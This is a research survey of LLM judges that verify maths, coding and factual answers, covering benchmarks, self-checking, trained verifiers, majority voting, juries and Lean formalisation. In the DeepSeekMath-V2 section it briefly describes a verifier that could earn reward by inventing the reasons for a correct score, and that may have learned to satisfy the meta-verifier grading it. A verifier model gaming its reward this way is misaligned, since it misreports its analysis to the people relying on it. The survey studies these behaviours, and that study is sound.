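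The low scores on ExpertQA, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, remain hard to explain. The leading systems score between 59% and 61%, even though they all have the source. In Seo's small, filtered and corrected sample of the same dataset, MiniCheck had a macro-F1 of 79, close to o1's. This suggests that problems with the labels or the wording of the claims lower the scores, but the filtering may also have removed the hardest cases. Settling the question would require people to relabel a random sample of ExpertQA without seeing any model's verdict.

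## Does a judge need to be able to solve the problem?

Judges get better at verification as models get better at solving problems, but they still misjudge many problems they can solve. Some failures may occur because the judge could not have done the task itself. A model that can't do olympiad mathematics has little chance of finding the flaw in an olympiad proof, whatever its training data. But if this explained most failures, judges would rarely misjudge problems they can solve.

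### Solving and judging the same questions

*JudgeBench*, built in 2024, contains 350 pairs of answers to questions with known solutions: 154 pairs on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. It includes only questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer, both written by GPT-4o, so their style is similar and does little to show which is right. *JudgeBench* scores judges by a form of consistent accuracy.

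The team also had four of the judges solve the questions themselves.

| Model | All: solved | All: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged | Maths: solved | Maths: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 57% | 74% | 60% | 59% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 64% | 88% | 64% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58% | 57% | 67% | 50% | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 47% | 64% | 26% | 38% | 64% |

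(The published solving scores for Llama in mathematics and reasoning fit the number of questions only if they are the wrong way round, so the table uses the reasoning figure for mathematics.)

The overall scores for solving and judging are within about two points of each other for three models and seven points apart for Gemini. The team concludes that the two abilities are highly correlated. But similar scores don't mean that the tasks are equally hard, because guessing would get 25% of the pairs right but solve fewer of the questions. GPT-4o's solving score is also near 50% partly because the team dropped questions that it always or never got right.

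The overall scores also combine opposite results from different subjects. All four models judged better than they solved in mathematics, but in coding they solved better than they judged, by 14 to 38 points. A model can solve a coding problem with any approach that works, whereas judging someone else's program may require it to trace unfamiliar code and find the one case where the program fails. JEV, the commercial judge that writes no explanation, had the same difficulty with code.

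The coding weakness disappeared with o3-mini, a reasoning model that judged all 42 coding pairs correctly at its highest effort setting and 81% of the pairs overall. GPT-6 Astra later scored 93% overall in the tests by Li and colleagues. By contrast, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that compares numerical representations of texts without writing any reasoning. That judge scored 47.5%, indistinguishable from guessing.

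### Which solutions judges get wrong

A judge's score on a benchmark depends on the judge, how hard the problems are and who wrote the solutions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated these influences in *Variation in Verification*. They had GPT-4o and 14 open models attempt each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and everyday-language reasoning 64 times. They measured difficulty by the average share of attempts that succeeded. Every model then judged up to eight solutions per problem from each model, half of them correct where possible. The judge wrote out its reasoning before answering "correct" or "incorrect".

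Harder problems mainly made judges reject more correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which fails when their own answer is wrong. On hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own working in 39% of its false rejections.

This habit can make a judge worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks the same wrong one. It will reject every right answer and, if the wrong answers are evenly split between the two wrong options, accept half of those. Its TPR is 0% and its TNR 50%, for an average of 25%. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason judges scored below 50% on some hard reasoning questions. If the answer could be any number, wrong answers would seldom match the judge's own, and it would reject almost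 everything.

A judge that can't solve the problem should therefore be too strict if it works by comparing answers. But weak judges on *Hard2Verify* were too lenient and accepted nearly every step. Most of those problems ask for proofs, so there is often no short answer to compare. Lack of ability may still explain why these judges missed the errors, but it doesn't explain why they accept steps they can't check.

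The strength of the model that wrote the solution mainly affected how many errors judges caught. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so harder problems do not explain the drop. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic slips or left the answer unfinished. Stronger models' wrong solutions tended to be internally consistent, so a judge that looks for contradictions would miss the error.

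Some of the 51-point drop may have other causes. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer and may share blind spots. If the answer key contains mistakes, they will also make up a larger share of a strong model's supposed errors than of a weak model's.

The strength of the judge mattered too. Averaged over all problems, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the judge's ability to solve problems. But the relationship depended on difficulty:

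- On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were clearly better judges, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard ones, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%.
- On the easiest, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about ten points.

The result on easy problems is the clearest evidence that being able to solve a problem is not enough to judge solutions to it. Both models could reach the right answer, but one was worse at recognising errors in other models' solutions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that extra ability did not help on hard problems because none of their models was strong enough. Testing newer models could show whether this is right.

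*AgentJudgeBench*, a benchmark of 3,808 tool-calling tasks, found a similar plateau. Without the correct answer, judges of every size levelled off at 77–82% on hard tasks. Giving them the answer sometimes made their verdicts worse, which suggests that being unable to find it themselves was not the only reason they failed.

### Models that check their own solutions

When a model checks its own solutions, the solver and the judge have the same underlying ability. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judge their own solutions, using the expert-marked steps of *Hard2Verify*. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the model got right when solving with the share it labelled correctly when judging. On all but a few problems, the model labelled more steps correctly than it had solved. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier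 may not need to be as powerful as the best solvers.

However, the share of steps labelled correctly is raw accuracy, which makes lenient judges look better than they are. A judge that accepts every step is right whenever the solver is, so it gets the same score. To beat the solver, a judge only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. Llama-3.3-70B missed nine in ten wrong steps but still labelled 61% of all steps correctly, so it would seem better at verifying than the original models were at solving (58%).

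Results for whole solutions are better evidence that a judge can check work it could not have produced. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 flawless solutions out of 72. But based on the published percentages, when it judged all 200 solutions, it passed 41 of the 42 flawless ones and rejected 93 of the 158 flawed ones. It was much less reliable at finding the error. The first step it flagged matched the experts' first wrong step in only 38 of the flawed solutions, so it pointed to the wrong place in more than half of its correct rejections.

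Stronger models' errors were again harder to catch, though the order did not match solving strength exactly. All three judges caught the largest share of errors in solutions by Claude, the weakest solver. Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, although GPT-5 wrote more solutions without errors.

Self-checking looks much harder on JudgeBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 64% when judging GPT-4o's answers but 45% when judging its own. GPT-4o scored about the same on both sets, with 57% on its own answers and 54% on Claude's. JudgeBench and *Hard2Verify* give different results on self-checking largely because they measure different things. JudgeBench keeps only questions on which the model's answers vary, and the judge must choose the right answer in both orders of presentation. On *Hard2Verify*, a judge also gets credit for accepting routine correct steps, so it can label most steps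 correctly and still miss the error that invalidates the proof.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the gain from verification by subtracting the solver's accuracy from the share of accepted solutions that were right. This measure exposes leniency because a judge that accepts everything scores zero. Across nine datasets, models gained least from checking their own solutions, and better solvers gained no more than weaker ones. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

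This pattern may arise partly because the few problems a strong model gets wrong are likely to be hard. Lu and colleagues suggest that it also arises because reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model may then add little, especially if the model still has the misconception that caused the error.

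The gains were largest on mathematical and logical tasks. That makes sense for a puzzle such as Sudoku, where anyone can check a completed grid against the rules, even if they couldn't have solved it. Isolated factual claims can't be checked this way. *The Future of Facts* (2026) studied such claims using invented facts and found that models were better at verifying the facts than at stating them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the training data.

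### Misjudging a problem the model can solve

Average scores can't show whether a judge fails on the same problems it fails to solve. *S2J* (short for "solve to judge"; Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared solving and judging problem by problem. The judges chose between a right and a wrong answer. Better solvers were better judges on average, and all the judges reached about 95% accuracy when the prompt also included the correct answer. Without it, they chose the wrong answer on 15% to 35% of the problems they had solved.

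In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1. The task is to find the point that must lie on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Putting in x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2. The point is (8, 2) and the answer is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this problem correctly, but as a judge it preferred an answer that halved the 4 to get (2, 2) and a total of 4. It praised the halving and criticised the correct answer for using (8, 2).

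Sun and colleagues found that models are worse at solving problems when their task is to judge. In this example, the model had the ability it needed but did not use it to check the two answers.

The 15–35% range probably overstates this problem, because a lucky guess counts as solving. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 misjudged 15% of the MATH competition problems it had solved. On GPQA, which has multiple-choice science questions whose answers are easier to guess, it misjudged 47% of those it had solved, barely better than chance. Measuring how much solving helps would also require the error rate on problems the judge failed to solve.

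### The same base model with different training

Correlations across models can't separate the effect of solving ability from the effects of training. Models that solve more problems are usually newer and larger, with more training in reasoning, and many have also learned to check their own work. Any of these differences could improve both solving and judging. A better test starts from one base model and changes only what it learns to do.

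Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three sizes of Qwen2.5 in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. Both copies had the same number of training steps. The table shows how accurately each copy then judged a different model's solutions.

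| Base model | No extra training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 46% | 46% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 60% | 55% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 64% | 69% | 70% |

The two trained copies of each model solved nearly the same share of problems. The smallest model's copies solved 20% and 22%, but the copy trained to judge was 16 points better at judging. Training can therefore change judging ability a great deal while solving ability stays almost the same. For the largest model, the judging advantage was less than a point, so this effect may not carry over to the much larger models that developers use as judges.

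Training barely improved the smallest model's ability to solve problems. Its accuracy rose by at most two points on four tests in which the team took the most common of many answers. Its results therefore don't show that better solving fails to help judging.

Sun and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B also supports training judgment directly. The model wrote its own solution before choosing between two answers, and the team rewarded the solution, the verdict, or both. Before training, the model chose the correct answer in 57% of pairs. Rewarding only the solution lowered this to 53%, rewarding only the verdict raised it to 63%, and rewarding both raised it to 66%. Among the problems the model solved, the share it misjudged fell from 37% to 21% with both rewards.

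Adding human preference data to the mathematics and knowledge questions did no visible harm in this experiment. Accuracy on the correctness pairs rose from 63% to 66%, and the judge still misjudged 21% of the problems it had solved. Chat preferences therefore need not damage a judge that also learns to check correctness, but the experiment does not show what happens when a judge is trained on them alone.

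To test whether judges miss errors because of their training or because they can't solve the problems, researchers could train copies of one base model on chat votes alone, on pairs of right and wrong solutions, or on labels for individual steps. They would need to confirm that the copies still solved the same problems, then have each copy judge the same solutions as pairs, as single answers and step by step. If the copy trained on chat votes missed more errors in problems that all the copies could solve, the cause would be its training. If all the copies failed mainly on problems that none could solve, lack of ability would be the better explanation.

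## What improves verification, and what that says about the cause

A remedy that works suggests what the judge was missing. Giving judges the source document raised their balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact by about 20 points, so they had lacked evidence. Naming the error types in the prompt let a judge catch many omissions it could recognise but had overlooked. Most other remedies change several things at once, so their results are harder to interpret.

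### Broader training data

After finding that existing judge data favoured chat, Xu and colleagues built a set of 2.5 million samples for their FARE judges. It covers five tasks: choosing between two answers, finding errors in individual steps, verifying an answer with a reference, verifying one without, and giving a single score. To create new samples, the team had 12 models write up to 20 answers to questions with known solutions, then sorted the answers into right and wrong. They also used a program to insert errors, such as a missing argument, into correct function calls.

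Most samples came with the right verdict but no written critique to learn from. The FARE judges therefore learned from their own critiques, in a loop called rejection sampling:

1. The model judges each sample in a new batch four times.
2. The team discards every judgment with the wrong verdict and keeps one of the correct ones at random. If all four are wrong, it drops the sample.
3. The model trains on the judgments that remain, starting with the samples it found easiest.
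4. The updated model repeats the process on the next batch.

The table compares the FARE judges with the models they started from. RM-Bench, like JudgeBench, consists of pairs of answers. When2Call tests whether a judge can identify when a model should call a tool, ask a question or refuse.

| Test | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | 8B starting model | FARE-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 73.9 | 84.4 | 38.3 | 63.5 |
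| When2Call | 61.3 | 76.7 | 59.7 | 80.3 |
| JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 | 48.3 | 55.7 |
| RM-Bench | 89.9 | 90.5 | 78.1 | 79.2 |

The 8B comparison exaggerates the benefit because the team started from a base model with only brief training, having found the finished Qwen3-8B hard to train further. The finished model scores 56.7 on ProcessBench with its thinking mode off, only about seven points below FARE-8B.

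Both judges improved much more at finding wrong steps and judging tool calls than on RM-Bench, as one would expect if they had lacked practice at those tasks. The loop also suggests that they already had some of the ability, since a model can learn only from samples it judges correctly at least once in four tries. This evidence is weak for pairs, where random guessing would be right at least once in four tries 94% of the time, but stronger for naming the wrong step in a long solution, which is much harder to guess.

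All the step-level training data is mathematics, as is ProcessBench, so the results don't show whether FARE can find errors in scientific reasoning or code. The When2Call gain is also less surprising because the training set included samples from the same source. The team did not train a version without the step-level data, so it is unclear how much of the ProcessBench gain came from that data rather than from the other four tasks.

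Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) had a similar result for fact-checking in an older paper, *Foundational Autoraters*. They collected 5.3 million human judgments covering 102 evaluation tasks and used them to train FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter judge. FLAMe scored 81.1 on a sample of LLM-AggreFact, slightly above GPT-4 at 80.6, while PaLM 2, the model it was trained from, scored 54.8. The training data did not include LLM-AggreFact, but it did include several other collections of claims and summaries labelled for factual support.

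Some of the improvement probably came from a better threshold. PaLM 2 scored only 29 on claims from Wikipedia, well below the 50 expected from a coin toss, which suggests that it gave nearly the same verdict every time. More than half of FLAMe's training data consisted of ordinary comparisons and ratings, so a judge can learn from these and still check facts well if it also learns from labels for factual support. Vu and colleagues then trained FLAMe for another 50 steps on pairs alone. Its LLM-AggreFact score hardly changed, at 80.8, but 50 steps are too few to show the effect of prolonged training on pairs.

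### Trained proof checkers

FARE and FLAMe learned many tasks at once, but *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) separated practice at checking from practice at solving. The study trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, for the same number of updates. One copy learned to label steps from PRM800K, the collection of human step labels. Another learned from computer-checked proofs. The third learned only to solve problems, with a reward for the right final answer.

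The computer-checked labels came from Lean, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. A model wrote each proof as a series of ordinary sentences, each paired with Lean code, without seeing whether the code worked. Steps before the first failure counted as correct, and the failed step and everything after it counted as wrong. A second model then looked for failures caused by the code rather than the mathematics, and the team removed those it could not repair. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human annotation.

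Both copies that learned to check steps had a reward designed to prevent leniency. For a flawed proof, 70% of the reward depended on the share of correct steps accepted multiplied by the share of wrong steps rejected. If the last two steps of a six-step proof are wrong and the judge flags only the sixth, the shares are 1 and 0.5, so their product is 0.5. If it accepts all six steps, it gets zero for this part.

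The first column below gives the share of proofs in which the judge labelled every step correctly. The Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench columns give balanced accuracy on whole proofs, where guessing would score 50.

| Qwen3-4B trained on | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 52.4 |
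| Human step labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Lean step labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| *Claude Fable 5.1, prompted only* | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 85.4 |

Training on step labels greatly improved scores on these tests, while training on solving problems brought no real improvement on any of them. This is good evidence that a small model's failures at checking come partly from a lack of practice at checking. But Qwen3-4B already had a lot of mathematical training, and the extra problems may not have made it much better at solving. The untrained model's score of 37.1 on Hard2Verify also makes it look weaker than it is. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted unreadable output as wrong, which probably explains why the model scored below chance.

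The human step labels, which come from problems with short answers, beat the Lean step labels only on ProcessBench, which consists largely of such problems. The Lean labels did better on proofs but made almost no difference on ProcessBench. Even a judge trained on mathematical steps may therefore do badly on another kind of mathematics, so poor transfer is not limited to judges trained on chat.

General ability still matters a great deal. With only a prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 beat the best trained copy by 13 points on Hard2Verify and 19 on IMO-GradingBench. None of the four 2026 models in the study matched the 89.7 GPT-5 scored on whole Hard2Verify solutions in 2025, though the prompts differed. Faulty labels may be limiting these scores. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* examined 20 IMO-GradingBench proofs that human graders had accepted and GPT-5 had rejected. Nine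 contained a critical error the graders had missed, nine had a minor flaw, and GPT-5's objection was baseless in only two.

Developers have also trained proof checkers on a much larger scale. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models rewarded for right final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. The team therefore had mathematicians score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its score. The verifier received a larger reward when its prediction was closer to the mathematicians' score.

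A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing the reasons. To prevent this, the team added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. When the meta-verifier's rating was added to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy at predicting scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so some of it may reflect the verifier learning to satisfy that model. Even so, judges with equally accurate verdicts can differ greatly in the quality of their reasons.

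As the proofs became harder to label, Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every analysis that reported a problem. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that scored it lowest, and a perfect score if it confirmed none of the reported problems. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

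The finished model both writes and checks proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computation, starting with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof. The proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and mathematicians then confirmed them. The results show that a trained checker can guide a search for correct proofs, but they don't measure how often a single check is right.

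### Longer thinking and repeated votes

The effect of thinking time is easier to isolate because some models have a setting for it. Pandit and colleagues tested three models on Hard2Verify at low and high reasoning effort. The step score rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B, from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B, and from about 76 to 86 for GPT-5. The models, their training and the solutions stayed the same, so these judges must have been able to find more errors than they did at low effort.

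Spending the extra computation on votes left the score close to that of a single short judgment. Pandit and colleagues collected 32 short judgments of each solution from gpt-oss-20B and took majority votes on each step over 4 to 16 of them. They suggest that several rushed readings can't replace a careful one because steps have to be worked through in order.

Majority voting also reinforces whatever a judge does most of the time. Suppose a judge catches a certain error in 30% of readings, and its readings are independent. With five readings, a majority will catch the error only 16% of the time, while at least one reading will catch it 83% of the time. Acting on a single objection therefore catches more errors, but it also produces more false alarms.

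*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* uses a verifier that rejects a proof if any check finds a flaw. The best version first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as a check finds an error. On 1,000 olympiad solutions, this raised GPT-5 mini's balanced F1 from 76.8 to 83.3. The share of flawed proofs it rejected rose from about 66% to 82%, while the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%. Majority voting made almost no difference.

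Dividing the proof into parts worked better than repeating the check, and for GPT-5 mini it also helped more than longer thinking that used the same amount of computation. Even a single pass through the proof helped if the model examined one small part at a time. A judge that reads the whole proof quickly may therefore pay too little attention to each part. But the method depends on the judge raising sensible objections. When Qwen3-30B rejected proofs that human graders had accepted, 18 of the 20 objections examined were baseless.

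Training can make written reasoning unnecessary for some judges. FARE-8B scored about the same on ProcessBench when Xu and colleagues told it to give only a verdict. But FARE-20B's score fell from 84.4 to 73.3 without its reasoning, which is roughly what the original gpt-oss-20B scored with brief reasoning.

### Labelling every step or naming one

The form of the request also matters. Pandit and colleagues either asked the judge to name the first error directly, or asked it to label every step and took the first step labelled wrong. The table shows the counts implied by the published scores. Each cell gives the result for the direct request, then for labelling every step.

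| Judge | Balanced F1 | Flawless solutions passed, of 42 | First errors found, of 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 → 75.7 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 → 62.8 | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 → 57.8 | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 → 33.6 | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3 → 29.1 | 29 → 41 | 36 → 27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 → 11.9 | 39 → 41 | 19 → 10 |

The team suggests that labelling every step makes a judge inspect each one more closely, and that this helps only if the judge is capable enough. The counts only partly support this. GPT-5 found eight more errors, but Gemini found two fewer, and its score rose only because it rejected fewer flawless solutions. All six judges accepted more flawless solutions when they labelled every step, but the three lowest-scoring judges also missed more errors, so their scores fell.

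The direct request asks where the error is, which may encourage a judge to find something wrong. Whatever the reason, a judge's leniency depends on the form of the question as well as on its training. The best format also differs between judges, so a comparison that uses one format for all of them will favour some.

### Pooling several judges' findings

The Reasoning Jury, by Wang and colleagues, has several models examine the same solution. In the first phase, the jurors work alone, so they can't influence one another. Each lists the defects it finds, with the step numbers, an explanation, a severity rating and a quotation as evidence.

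The second phase combines the lists into one verdict in either of two ways. In consolidation, one model checks every reported defect against the solution, removes those it can't confirm, merges duplicates and adds any the jurors missed. In deliberation, the jurors take turns debating the defects. A moderator decides who speaks next and when to stop, but it isn't shown the problem or the solution, so it can't easily steer the jurors towards a conclusion of its own.

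To see how much the discussion contributes, the team also applied two simple rules to the same first-phase lists. A majority vote flags a step if more than half of the jurors flagged it, and a union flags it if any juror did. The table shows balanced F1 on the Hard2Verify steps.

| Jury | Best juror alone | Majority vote | Union | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and four others | 83.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
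| The same four without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Five smaller open models | 65.4 | 54.9 | 79.4 | 80.8 |

Most of the improvement came from taking the union of the jurors' findings. For the smaller open models, the union accounts for 14 of the 15.4 points gained. Majority voting did worse than the best juror every time because jurors seldom flagged exactly the same step. Among the smaller models, majority voting found 38% of the wrong steps, while the union found 79% because it keeps errors that only one juror noticed.

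Pooling works well here partly because the first-phase prompt tells jurors to drop vague objections. Most of the remaining objections are sound, so combining them adds few false alarms. But the same prompt lowers the jurors' individual scores, which makes the jury's gain look larger. A jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120B scored 82.3, while each copy alone scored between 67 and 69. With the original Hard2Verify prompt, a single gpt-oss-120B scored 74.6, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about eight points.

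The three copies had the same training and knowledge, so neither can explain why one caught an error that another missed. The model must have been able to catch many of these errors but did not do so on every reading. A jury's performance was still limited by the ability of its models. Three copies of the weaker Qwen3.6-27B scored at most 61 individually and 72.5 together, well below the gpt-oss jury. GPT-5.4, already much stronger than the other jurors, gained almost nothing from being combined with them.

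The jury can also be cheap. Judging all 200 solutions with three copies of gpt-oss-120B cost $12.35 with deliberation and $6.50 with consolidation. Consolidation scored 80.3, while a single reading by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and cost $79.13. Deliberation used 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus, but each token cost far less. Deliberation is slow because the jurors must respond in turn.

The benchmark scores only which steps the jury flagged, not whether its explanations were right. In a separate test, another model retried contest problems after the jury had flagged steps in that model's solutions. It solved 71.2% when told only which steps were wrong and 76.2% when also given the explanations and severity ratings, so the explanations were often useful, though some may have been wrong.

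### Replacing the judge with a formal proof

Developers can use Lean instead of an LLM judge to check the proof itself. Once someone has written a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, a small trusted part of the program, called the kernel, checks every inference, regardless of how long the proof is or how confidently it is worded.

But someone must still confirm that the formal version means the same as the original. Lean will reject the bookshop line 2 × 45 = 80, but if the translator writes 2 × 40 = 80 instead, Lean will correctly accept it and the mistake in the original will go unnoticed. *FaithformBench* (2026) therefore requires invalid arguments to be translated faithfully too, since a translator that repairs errors prevents the checker from finding them.

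*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a subtler example, the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1.) One Lean version leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point, which makes it false because an empty set has no point where the function could attain a maximum. Another swaps the order of "there is" and "for every". In the original theorem, there is one point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. In the swapped version, for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself.

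According to *The Faithfulness Gap*, current translation systems accept both faulty versions as well as the correct one. The swapped version is more dangerous because anyone can prove it and then appear to have proved the real theorem. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tests translation on 227 statements from university textbooks, therefore sets two separate requirements for a translation: it must be valid Lean code, and it must express the same claim as the original statement.

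Checking someone's argument takes more than translating the theorem correctly. A formal proof can reach the same conclusion by a different route, which shows that the theorem is true but leaves the original reasoning unchecked. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) addresses this for proofs from Euclid's *Elements* by dividing each one into parts and matching the formal proof to them. It notes that earlier work relied on rough measures, such as asking an LLM judge whether two versions meant the same thing.

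The LLM judge is therefore still needed, but for a smaller task. In *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to help grade ordinary proofs, a language model compares each Lean statement with the proof step it should represent. It scores whether the two concern the same objects, whether the implication runs in the same direction, and whether assumptions and conclusions have kept their roles. A statement passes only if its total score and all the most important individual scores are high enough. Comparing two short statements should be easier than checking a long proof, but the judge can still make mistakes.

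The labels in *LeanPRM* show how much the translation into Lean matters. Before removing the least reliable labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 99 proofs without seeing how they were labelled. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs that Lean had passed, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Some of those 20 may contain errors that Opus missed. Still, passing in Lean seems to be good evidence that the written proof is sound, while a failure may only mean that the Lean code was bad.

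Formal checking also takes a lot of computation. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* cites a system called Hilbert, which needs hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens on average to solve one Putnam problem. Lean offers little help with ordinary factual claims. It could check that a book published in 2018 was a year old in 2019, but someone would have to supply the publication date.

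### The remedies compared

The gains below come from different tests and are not comparable in size.

| Remedy | Measured gain | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the source document | About 20 points on LLM-AggreFact | Missing evidence |
| Naming error types in the prompt | Omissions caught rose from 31% to 79% | The judge did not know what to look for |
| Training on five judging tasks (FARE) | ProcessBench: 73.9 to 84.4 for the 20B model, 38.3 to 63.5 for the 8B | Training data, with some ability already present |
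| Training on 102 evaluation tasks (FLAMe) | LLM-AggreFact: 54.8 to 81.1 | Training data, including a missing threshold |
| Training a 4B model to solve problems | None | Counts against solving practice as the missing ingredient |
| Training the same 4B model on Lean step labels | IMO-GradingBench: 53.8 to 66.4 | Training data |
| Rewarding sound reasons as well as scores | Quality of analyses: 0.85 to 0.96, with the same accuracy on scores | Training had rewarded the verdict alone |
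| Longer thinking, gpt-oss-120B | Hard2Verify: 61.5 to 74.6 | Too little thinking time |
| Majority vote over short judgments | Almost none | The judge makes many of the same mistakes in most readings |
| Rejecting a proof if any check finds a flaw, GPT-5 mini | IMO-GradingBench: 76.8 to 83.3 | Too little attention to each part |
| Labelling every step | GPT-5: 69.7 to 75.7; Seed-OSS-36B: 45.2 to 33.6 | Leniency depends partly on the request |
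| Pooling findings from three copies of gpt-oss-120B | Hard2Verify: 67–69 to 82.3, or about 8 points over the better single prompt | One reading misses errors that the model can find |
| Formal proof in Lean | Reliable checking of the formal proof, but not of the translation | Judges are unreliable at checking inferences |
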